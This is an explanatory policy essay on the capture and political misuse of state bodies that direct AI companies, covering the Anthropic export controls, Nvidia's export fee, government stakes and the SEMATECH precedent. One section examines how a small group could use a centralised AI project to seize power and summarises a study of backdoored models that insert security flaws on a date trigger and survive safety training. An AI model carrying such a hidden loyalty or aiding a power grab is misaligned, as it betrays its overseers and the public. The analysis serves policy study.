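Observers disagreed about who had won when Trump signed the AI executive order. Politico called it the industry's latest victory, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Cooksey called it only a "minor win" and thought Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight.

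The episode falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard on each point. It is unclear that a 90-day review served the public better than a 30-day one. A longer review gives testers more time to find weaknesses, but it also delays useful models and needs more staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, a 90-day window would leave the government with about six models under review at any time, and a 30-day window would leave it with about two.

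The change was also smaller than it sounds, because both versions were voluntary and set only a maximum. A company could have offered the government five days under either. And the shorter window did not address Sacks's worry that a later president might make the scheme compulsory.

The industry was divided, so its intentions are unclear too. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with them, reportedly opposed it. Either side could have had selfish reasons. Anthropic was already holding Mythos back, so the scheme would have changed little for it, whereas a rival trying to catch up might have feared any delay. Pigman relays a report that companies had asked for a 14-day window. The final figure lies between that and the officials' 90 days, much as Peltzman's model would predict, but ordinary bargaining also often ends in a compromise.

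Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft as about the mildest serious response the government could have made. Lawfare, which published their article in May, now lists Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's staff, although his biography on the article did not mention the company. Anthropic wanted the order, so readers should know about the connection, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

To tell capture from ordinary persuasion, an investigator would need the successive drafts, notes of the calls, and the testers' views. If the testers had said they needed 90 days, and the White House cut the period to 30 after a donor's call without consulting them, that would be strong evidence of capture. If they had said they could find most weaknesses within three weeks, the cut was a sensible correction, no matter who asked for it. Evidence of a favour in return would also matter, and so would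 a pattern of such changes, because Carpenter and Moss's definition requires policy to move towards the industry repeatedly.

The episode does show unequal access. The same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked in an open letter for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% of Republican voters wanted pre-release testing. Sacks needed only a telephone call to stop a text that several agencies had negotiated for weeks. But one of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation," so he may have needed little persuading.

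### Conditions that raise the risk

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI has all three features. In the licensing example, each of the five operators gains $160 million a year from the rule and will pay to defend it. If 500 operators shared the same $800 million, each would get $1.6 million and might leave the lobbying to the others. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so they can coordinate easily when they agree.

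Secrecy can add to the risk of capture. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the order covers. There is a good reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it might help attackers. But if officials wrongly left out a favoured company's model, almost nobody outside government could discover the mistake. Laffont and Tirole expect an official's silence to be most valuable in this situation.

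Companies have more to gain from lobbying when officials can decide case by case than when they must apply a general rule. Under the order, officials and developers jointly choose the trusted partners that get a powerful model early, and a bank on the list can repair its software before its competitors can. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but scrutinized OpenAI less closely when it expanded access to a nearly as capable model. Officials may have had a good reason, but without published criteria, other companies can't tell whether they would do better by improving their security or by lobbying.

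Organised opponents make capture harder, and AI companies have many, including conservative activists, safety groups, consumer advocates who worry about electricity bills, and rival AI companies. But opponents can try to capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition.

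Opposition also depends on the issue. Households notice higher electricity bills, and carmakers notice when they can't buy memory chips. If a state body gave a large AI company 20 million GPU-hours that would otherwise have gone to 2,000 university groups, each group would lose 10,000 hours and might never learn why. The other losers would include some start-ups that didn't exist yet.

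## When does the state body gain improper control over the companies?

Officials can often pressure companies without any special power, because an official who can grant a licence, a contract or a block of GPU-hours can usually also withhold it.

### How a lawful power becomes leverage

Whether a company gives in to a demand depends on what refusing would cost, which can be a lot even if the company would win in court. Suppose an AI company sells $1 billion a month to foreign customers. An official wants it to drop a client that brings in $300 million a year, and hints at an export ban if it refuses. A judge would take three months to lift an unlawful ban, and the company would lose $3 billion in sales in that time. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the official would impose the ban, its expected loss from refusing is $600 million, so it drops the client. The official never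 issues an order, and no court hears the case. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic also never reached a judge, although Anthropic refused to give in.

Officials can more easily hide an improper motive when they decide on licences and contracts. A company usually has no right to a defence contract or an export licence, and it can rarely prove that an official refused for a bad reason when several good ones were available. A shareholding can give the state votes or a veto. Even shares without votes give it influence, because managers will hesitate to annoy a large owner that also writes the rules.

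Control of compute would be an allocating body's strongest lever, and the body could use it against a company without taking any chips away. If compute grew at the rate OpenAI's did between 2023 and 2025, a company whose allocation stayed flat for a year would end up with no more than about a third of the compute of a rival that kept pace. Officials could blame scarcity, and that explanation would often be true.

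### Three tests for a proper order

Officials' motives are hard to observe. Three things that outsiders can check help to separate legitimate direction from politicised control.

| Test | Legitimate direction | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The Pentagon places a priority order for GPUs for an approved programme. | An official holds up a permit to get something the permit law does not mention. |
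| Equal treatment | Every model above a published danger threshold goes through the same review. | One company must stop selling while a rival with a similar model carries on. |
| Reasons open to review | The official gives written reasons, and a judge or inspector can examine the evidence. | The company gets a private letter or a telephone call. |

The three tests do not carry equal weight. Officials sometimes have to keep intelligence secret, so a decision that fails only the last test may still be honest. But an order without legal authority is improper even if the motive is good. The tests are also less useful for detecting careful abuse than careless abuse, because a clever official could pass all three with a general rule that fits only one company.

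### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

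The government cited national security but did not publish the letter. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports an official's account that another company had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the other company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that similar tricks worked on other public models. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic and earns money when Anthropic grows, so a plan to hurt a competitor is not the most likely explanation for its warning.

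Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to some approved American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on standards for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

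The order had a plausible but stretched legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends private letters requiring a licence for sales to particular buyers, mostly sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used such a letter to cut off every foreigner. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reports that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Few of Fable's foreign users had any connection to foreign military intelligence, though the government could answer that Anthropic had no way to tell which ones did.

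The record on equal treatment is mixed. Only Anthropic received an order, four months after the Pentagon had moved to label it a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected a grudge. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI agreed, while Anthropic had reportedly said no, so the difference in treatment may reflect how the companies responded. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

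The order did worst on whether its reasons could be reviewed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and were not required to. He denied that it was based on a telephone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that assessment. The export control law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review.

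None of this shows that officials acted for private or partisan ends, and the danger they described was serious. But the order made later requests harder to refuse. Ten days before that order, Trump had signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. The threat of restrictions makes those reviews voluntary mainly in name. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

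### Nvidia's licence fee and its chief executive

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China. It reversed the ban after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25% cut. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Trump had first demanded 50%, and that Huang himself had suggested 15% and then accepted 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

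The bargain is legally awkward because Congress has banned any fee in connection with an application for an export licence. The administration therefore collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a Commerce Department rule requires them to be tested in the United States on their way to China. Nvidia owes a 25% tariff when they enter the country. Almost all chips that stay in the United States are exempt from the tariff.

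Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, calls the tariff an illegal fee and a tax that Congress never approved, and says it may violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use and that no court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees. Dong's argument about the tariff's purpose is stronger, since Trump said of the earlier deal that he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something".

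Nvidia is the most obvious company to challenge the fee in court, but it has the least reason to, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, such as rival chip companies or American customers who wait longer because chips go to China. They would have to persuade a judge that the fee caused their loss.

The fee also weakens the security argument for export controls. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger that an H200 in China poses to the United States, and if the chip poses no danger, there is no reason to require a licence. Kessler has defended the sales by arguing that controlled exports strengthen American technology, but a government could approve them for that reason without charging a fee.

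The fee has raised little so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, which would bring in about $600 million if the full 25% applied to all of them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia then stopped shipping. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter.

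The government's influence over the company soon extended to its management. The chief executive resigned on 12 November over extramarital affairs, one of them with an executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. (He says he does not believe she was an agent.) The chair said the board did not intend to bring him back. The president and vice president then lobbied the directors, who reinstated him on 23 November.

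Accounts differ on what the White House offered. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Trump saying he assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities law if it rehired Huang. The sources in CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describe only a confirmation that Huang was not the target of a criminal investigation. Telling a board the truth about an investigation is defensible, but trading lenient enforcement for a personnel decision would fail all three tests, because no law lets a president choose Nvidia's chief executive, other companies got no such offer, and the talks were private.

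Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, reviewed the intelligence and put Nvidia's directors in touch with officials, though CBS's sources say he took no part in the final weekend's talks. Trump also had a personal interest, since he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. The White House says outside institutions manage the investments without his involvement.

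### The stake in Intel

In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Trump changed his mind after the two met, and within weeks the government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants and other support that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Intel had expected to receive this money without giving up shares.

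The deal did very well on paper, with the stake worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The stake gives the government little formal control, with no board seat and no special right to information. The "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives much more control because it lets the government veto some business decisions.

The greater difficulty with Intel is the government's own incentives, because it holds shares in the company and also decides on tariffs, subsidies and export licences for its competitors. A tariff that raised Intel's share price by 10% would add $3.6 billion to the April value of the government's stake, whether or not the tariff was good policy. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the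 teams and points out that Congress did not approve the investments.

### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in the leading AI developers, which would make the American public "a partner with the companies", but no deal has followed. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid households a dividend. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the stake under discussion in July at 5%. According to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, Trump has since told *Time* that he would not nationalise AI laboratories but "might" take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic,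 and he has considered a stake in Nvidia.

A company that depends on official goodwill might donate shares to protect itself, or to gain an advantage over rivals that donated none. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a gift from a payment that officials had extracted.

Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June, would require large AI companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would reduce a 10% stake to 5%. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

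Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance. The board representatives could put worker welfare, safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit. The commission would have half the votes, so it could block any ordinary resolution and would need only one other shareholder's support to pass one.

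Sanders makes two arguments for this. The first is that AI companies built their models from what millions of people wrote and made, so the public should share in the profits. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. His second argument is for democratic control, because a few executives now make decisions that could change everyone's work and safety.

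The payment is uncertain. A 5% distribution from $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, but fast-growing AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. The fund would have to sell shares, which would shrink its voting power, or wait for profits.

The bill would also tax new investment, because the fund would receive one free share for every share a company issued later. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the levy, with the fund and private owners each holding half. If it sells $10 billion of new shares, it will be worth $110 billion, of which the fund will own $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The original private owners will be left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. AI companies that constantly need money for chips would borrow more or build less.

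LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends a tax paid in shares by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports taxes paid in kind, but opponents would argue that taking half of a company's shares, including their voting rights, is a seizure of property that requires compensation.

Opponents mainly object that the state would be owner, customer and regulator at once. A safety official who delayed a model would reduce the value of the public's shares and perhaps the next household payment. An independent commission would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because Congress would still be spending the money. Sharing the gains and giving the public a say also need different tools. Non-voting shares or a higher tax on profits would share the gains without giving officials control. The public could get a say through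 a safety law, which would not make the public depend on the companies' success.

### What political ties do to companies

The best-known study of what happens when politicians can direct money towards companies is Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian's 2005 paper on more than 90,000 borrowers in Pakistan. They counted a firm as connected if one of its directors had stood for election. Connected firms borrowed 45% more than others and defaulted 50% more often. Government-owned banks favoured them but private banks did not, which makes it hard to argue that the connected firms were simply better customers. Khwaja and Mian estimated the cost to the economy at 0.3–1.9% of GDP a year. A body that allocates cheap compute would be in much the same position as those government banks, although American courts and newspapers would probably catch more of the abuse.

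Political connections also distort competition. Federico Cingano and Paolo Pinotti found in 2013 that Italian firms gained 5.7% in revenue on average from employing a local politician. Neither their exports nor their productivity grew, so the extra sales probably came from public buyers choosing them over better rivals. In areas with high public spending and corruption, the gain reached 22%.

These studies mostly measure what companies receive, but two others come closer to politicised control by examining what politicians get in return. Daniel Carvalho found in 2014 that Brazilian manufacturers eligible for loans from government banks expanded employment before elections in regions where the governor was an ally of the central government. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found a similar pattern in France, where chief executives with political connections created more jobs in contested areas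 during election years. The French case matters because those companies were not state-owned and France is a rich democracy.

The effect of state ownership on productivity is harder to measure, because governments often own companies that were already failing. David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy addressed this in 2006 by following the same factories before and after privatisation. Productivity rose by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, but fell by 3% in Russia. The effect evidently depends a great deal on who takes over and under what institutions. All of those factories had been state-owned under communism, so we can infer little from the results about a passive 10% stake in Intel.

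American evidence on public shareholdings comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in 2012 that banks with political connections were more likely to receive government investment, and that investments in them performed worse than those in unconnected banks. Congress had authorised the investment programme and set rules for it, and the government's current stakes have weaker safeguards.

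### Could a single state project help a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that a few people in control of the most advanced AI could use it to take over a country, which would be a much worse abuse than a favour to an ally. Applied to a single state-run project, their argument has four main premises.

The argument starts from the premise that illegal seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, collapsed after an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The premise is well supported, though plenty of coups have succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed.

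The next premise is that AI could replace many of those people. Mythos can already find and exploit software weaknesses faster than any human team could, and AI agents could take over much of the work of analysts, programmers and administrators. The premise therefore holds today for office work and computer networks, but replacing soldiers and police would require large numbers of capable robots or autonomous weapons under central control, which is still some way off.

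The replacements would also have to obey the group rather than the law. Its leaders could openly instruct the systems to obey them, or secretly train a hidden loyalty into them. A 2024 experiment gives some support to the second possibility. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. It would be much harder to build a loyalty that survived years of varied work and inspection.

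The last premise is specific to centralisation. If several developers have similar systems, one can inspect another's models, warn the public or help defend against an attack. A single project has no rival that can do this, and secrecy would keep most outsiders from seeing what its leaders were doing. A government can create this monopoly with the powers described earlier, by directing the country's large clusters to one project and restricting access to its models. During the Anthropic dispute, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That was a reasonable precaution for a few weeks, but if it became permanent, only officials would have access to the most capable systems.

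Davidson and colleagues also argue that private concentration carries a similar danger. A chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in models that the armed forces then buy. The executive would face no elections or inspectors general, and few of the disclosure duties that bind a public agency. A state project with a strong board and real oversight from Congress might therefore be safer than one dominant company.

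A single project has fewer leaders who might try to seize power than several companies of similar strength, but each would have a better chance of success. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a leader tries at each of five companies, and the same chance at a single state project. The single project is then more dangerous if having no rivals makes an attempt more than about five times as likely to succeed. Nobody can estimate that ratio with any confidence. It would be higher if the project already commanded the army and the police, and lower if the five companies all relied on the same cloud provider or the same few engineers for their security.

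## Which rules limit capture and distortion?

A legislature can write protections into a coordinating body's charter. Most work mainly against either capture or politicised control, and some make the other failure easier.

| Safeguard | What it mainly limits | What it costs | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate promoter and regulator | Reluctance to stop projects the same office has promoted | Slower approvals | A hostile government can staff the regulator to block companies |
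| Expiry date | Powers and subsidies that outlive their purpose | Investors can't count on support beyond the date | Politicians can demand favours at each renewal |
| Competitive awards | Favouritism of any kind | Months of bidding | Officials can write the specification to fit one bidder |
| Published allocation decisions | Hidden favours | Rivals and spies may learn who is about to train a large model | Companies can watch one another, which makes collusion easier |
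| Independent audit | Misspent money and false reports | Outsiders see secrets | A minister who picks the auditor can harass a company |
| Limits on outside interests | Officials who profit from their own decisions | Fewer experts to hire | Whoever grants exceptions gains power over the staff |
| Court review | Unlawful or vindictive orders | Months or years of delay | Rich companies can sue to delay rules they dislike |
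| In-house technical staff | Dependence on companies' own account of the facts | High salaries | Well-informed officials can apply pressure more precisely |

### The evidence for each safeguard

Japan separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In 2012 Japan created an independent regulator, as Congress had done when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The first reactor to meet the new standards did not restart until August 2015.

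Expiry dates rarely end programmes that have organised beneficiaries. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times since 1950. The Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, lost its power to make new loans in July 2015 when conservatives blocked its renewal, but Boeing and other exporters helped restore that power within about five months. A short expiry date works better for an emergency order. If an order allocating GPUs lapses after 90 days unless officials show that the shortage continues, nobody has to campaign in Congress to end it.

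The evidence on competitive awards is mixed. Audinga Baltrunaite and colleagues found in 2021 that when Italy gave officials more discretion over contracts, politically connected firms won a larger share and the average winner was less productive. But Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo found in 2018 that discretion led Italian officials to choose the same firms repeatedly without making the results worse. Some of those officials probably knew which firms did good work, and open bidding would have kept them from using that knowledge.

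Publication works best when the losers can check the figures themselves. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson studied a Ugandan campaign that printed in newspapers how much money the government sent to schools. The share of the grants that officials diverted fell from 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001, although other reforms may explain part of the fall. A list of the GPU-hours each applicant received would similarly let a rejected university group see what the winners got. Publishing it after a six-month delay would protect most commercial secrets, and an inspector could see any classified entries immediately.

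Experiments provide unusually good evidence for audits. In 2007 Benjamin Olken reported that missing spending on Indonesian village roads fell by about eight percentage points when villages knew an audit was certain. It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues showed in 2013 that auditors who were randomly assigned and paid from a common fund were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then polluted less. The companies in the White House Accord will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

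Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a state-run AI project have internal auditors who examine how it manages its risks, since a financial audit would not reveal whether the project was dangerous. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage, because the people who manage the risks have a reason to understate them.

The study of American patent examiners suggests that future jobs can influence officials, but there is little good evidence on how much a ban on taking such jobs helps. US law already forbids federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. The law exempts the president and vice president, and the official who appoints someone can often waive the rule for that person. If many of a body's AI experts need waivers, the person who signs them can punish those who disagree. It would be safer to have an independent ethics office decide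 on waivers.

Anthropic won a court ruling against the government's boycott six months after the boycott began. But businesses can also use the courts to block regulation, as in 2011, when business groups persuaded the D.C. Circuit to strike down a rule that helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the regulator had analysed the rule's costs badly. A charter could reduce the conflict between protecting individual companies and upholding regulation by letting judges quickly suspend an order aimed at one company, while general safety rules stay in force until the final judgment.

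Skilled staff seem to make a large difference. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a one-standard-deviation increase in the competence of a US federal office reduced contract delays by 23% and cost overruns by 29%. For CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models, IFP recommends 184 staff and a minimum budget of $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

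### SEMATECH

The consortium SEMATECH used several of these safeguards at once. In the mid-1980s Japanese chip makers were taking business from American ones, and Pentagon advisers warned that the armed forces would come to depend on foreign chips. Fourteen American companies joined SEMATECH, which spent about $200 million a year developing better ways to manufacture chips. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supplied almost half of the money. By the end of the partnership the government had paid $848 million and the members $863 million, according to the consortium's final report (SEMATECH, 1997).

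Under the U.S. Code, public money could cover no more than 50% of SEMATECH's research costs, and an independent commercial auditor had to report every year on how the consortium used the federal share. The law also exempted the agreement from federal contract rules. SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips, so it could not compete with its members. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a favourable account from a Washington think tank, explains that member companies ran the board and DARPA had a seat without a vote.

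This freedom let SEMATECH change direction quickly. It had planned to concentrate on its members' own manufacturing methods, but soon moved much of its money to the companies that made their equipment. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, a maker of machines that print circuit patterns on chips, but GCA still closed. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had become a source of cash for equipment makers.

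SEMATECH's rules also favoured large companies. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any tools developed with SEMATECH's help. SEMATECH suspended that rule in late 1991 after strong criticism, but members could still get the tools six to nine months early. Taxpayers were helping to pay for the members' head start over other American companies.

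More than half of SEMATECH's technical staff were engineers on loan from its members. They spread the results through the industry when they returned to their employers, but some also promoted their employers' pet projects. SEMATECH set up an investment council with open guidelines to control this. CSIS considers the loans important to SEMATECH's success, so banning them would probably have done more harm than good.

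The accounting firm Price Waterhouse audited SEMATECH, and GAO, Congress's auditor, checked the firm's work. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) judged the audit reliable, but noted that at least two members had included part of their contributions in claims for reimbursement. If the government matched a member's $10 million contribution and then repaid $4 million of it, the public would be paying $14 million of the $20 million total. On GAO's advice, the Pentagon also switched from quarterly to monthly advances, which left SEMATECH holding less unspent public money, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1993).

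In July 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to give up federal funding, and the consortium received its last appropriation, $50 million, in fiscal year 1996. The board's choice was not entirely free, because the government had long expected to stop paying. The Los Angeles Times article *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988) reported that the companies were due to take over all the funding eventually. In July 1992 GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to phase out direct funding, although members wanted it to continue. Admirers cite the vote as a rare case of an industry turning down a subsidy, but it is better evidence for having a funder that is willing to stop than for trusting an industry to restrain itself.

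### Did SEMATECH save the American chip industry?

American companies held 43% of the world chip market in 1988, against 46% for Japanese companies. By 1994 the Americans had 48% and the Japanese 36%, according to CSIS. SEMATECH's final report says the government received $34.7 billion in tax revenue in return for its $848 million. That figure is almost useless as a measure of success because it counts taxes from the member companies, which would have paid a great deal of tax without SEMATECH.

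Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of members and other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, using an equation of this form:

R = aM + bL + firm, year and age effects

After accounting for a company's research spending in the previous year, SEMATECH membership was associated with research spending that was lower by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A middle estimate of 1.4 points, applied to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, implies that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they otherwise would have.

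Irwin and Klenow think companies had been duplicating one another's research and saved money by sharing it. They argue this is a poor reason for a subsidy, because companies gain from sharing even without one. A subsidy would make more sense if it led companies to do research they had neglected because rivals could copy the results, but then the companies' research spending should have risen.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, also find that members' spending fell somewhat, but reject that conclusion. In economic models, companies that jointly commit to research can spend less even when some of the benefit leaks to rivals. Lower spending therefore doesn't show what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved public money. Flamm and Wang are sure only that many members found SEMATECH worthwhile, because those members kept paying after the subsidy ended. This suggests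 that SEMATECH was useful, but also that by 1996 the members no longer needed the government's half of the funding.

The industry also recovered partly because the dollar fell, a 1986 trade agreement limited cheap Japanese chips, and demand shifted from memory towards processors, where American companies were strong. SEMATECH probably saved its members money and helped some equipment makers, but nobody has isolated its effect on market share. GAO thought in 1992 that the consortium had protected the government's interests, but was unsure whether anyone could repeat its success.

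### Testing the National AGI Consortium

In a Hamiltonian Journal essay, Benson Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium that would use much of SEMATECH's charter. The consortium would help with permits and grid connections, arrange access to compute at the national laboratories, and fund research on evaluating and aligning AI models. Pham describes the design as rudimentary.

The riskiest clause gives the private sector a majority on the board. SEMATECH's board mostly chose manufacturing research, while Pham's would influence who gets the compute and electricity that AI companies need to compete. Suppose six of eleven directors come from member companies, and four of those six come from companies with large clusters. Those four would need only two more votes for a majority to reserve compute for jobs that use at least 10,000 GPUs at once, which most newcomers don't have.

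Matched funding discourages waste because members lose their own money too. But companies would probably contribute compute as well as cash, and the value of compute is easy to inflate. If a company contributes GPU-hours that list for $100 million but cost it $50 million to supply, and the government adds $100 million in cash, the company bears only a third of the real cost. Pham would also tie federal payments to milestones, which departs from SEMATECH's approach. CSIS thinks SEMATECH would very likely have broken up if a contract had fixed its targets years ahead.

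The five-year renewal is a weak check if the consortium's spending has already won it a coalition in Congress. A short term can also harm work that takes longer. CSIS criticises the idea that the research centre in the 2022 CHIPS Act could support itself after five years, and points to a successful Belgian centre that still gets a quarter of its budget from public funds after 40 years.

A ban on the consortium's own AGI products would keep it from competing with its members, but it could still help them compete with everyone else. Chip making had a fairly clear line between a better tool and the chip a company made with it. In AI, by contrast, a company that gets compute to study a model's reasoning may use what it learns in its next commercial model.

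Pham would add independent audits and oversight by the Defense Department. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger of giving the department that role. A company that refused the terms the Pentagon sought as a customer would have to rely on the same department for fair treatment in the consortium.

| Clause | Amendment against capture | Amendment against political misuse |
|---|---|---|
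| Private-sector majority | Independent directors decide allocations, and directors leave the room when their own company applies | Fixed terms, so that no president can dismiss a director over a decision |
| Matched funding | Audited cost as the value of donated compute, and lower dues for small companies | A formula for federal payments, so that officials can't withhold them from a company they dislike |
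| Five-year renewal | Automatic closure unless an outside evaluation finds a public benefit | One vote on the whole charter, with no separate vote on any member |
| No products | Release of research results to members and non-members on the same day | No official role in choosing which company's models benefit |
| Audit and Pentagon oversight | An auditor chosen by GAO | Oversight by an agency that buys nothing from the members |

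Some of these amendments conflict with each other. A president who appoints all the independent directors could fill the board with allies, and fixed terms would then protect those allies from the next president. Staggered terms and nominations from both parties would reduce this danger but would also slow appointments.

Libertarian critics would probably remove compute and research money from the charter and leave only permits and grid connections. Pham's reply that the government would merely create the conditions for competition is a good answer for permits, but anyone who allocates scarce compute influences who wins. Conservatives who accept the goal but doubt that the government can run such a programme would want a small pilot first. Both protections would also need a rule for publishing allocations and an appeal for rejected applicants, and Pham's outline has neither.

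### IFP's five criteria

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. IFP replied in August with 23 recommendations. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the shorter version, admit that they are not certain pacing would do more good than harm, partly because the government might regulate badly. They therefore want any measure to meet five criteria:

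- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little or has clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

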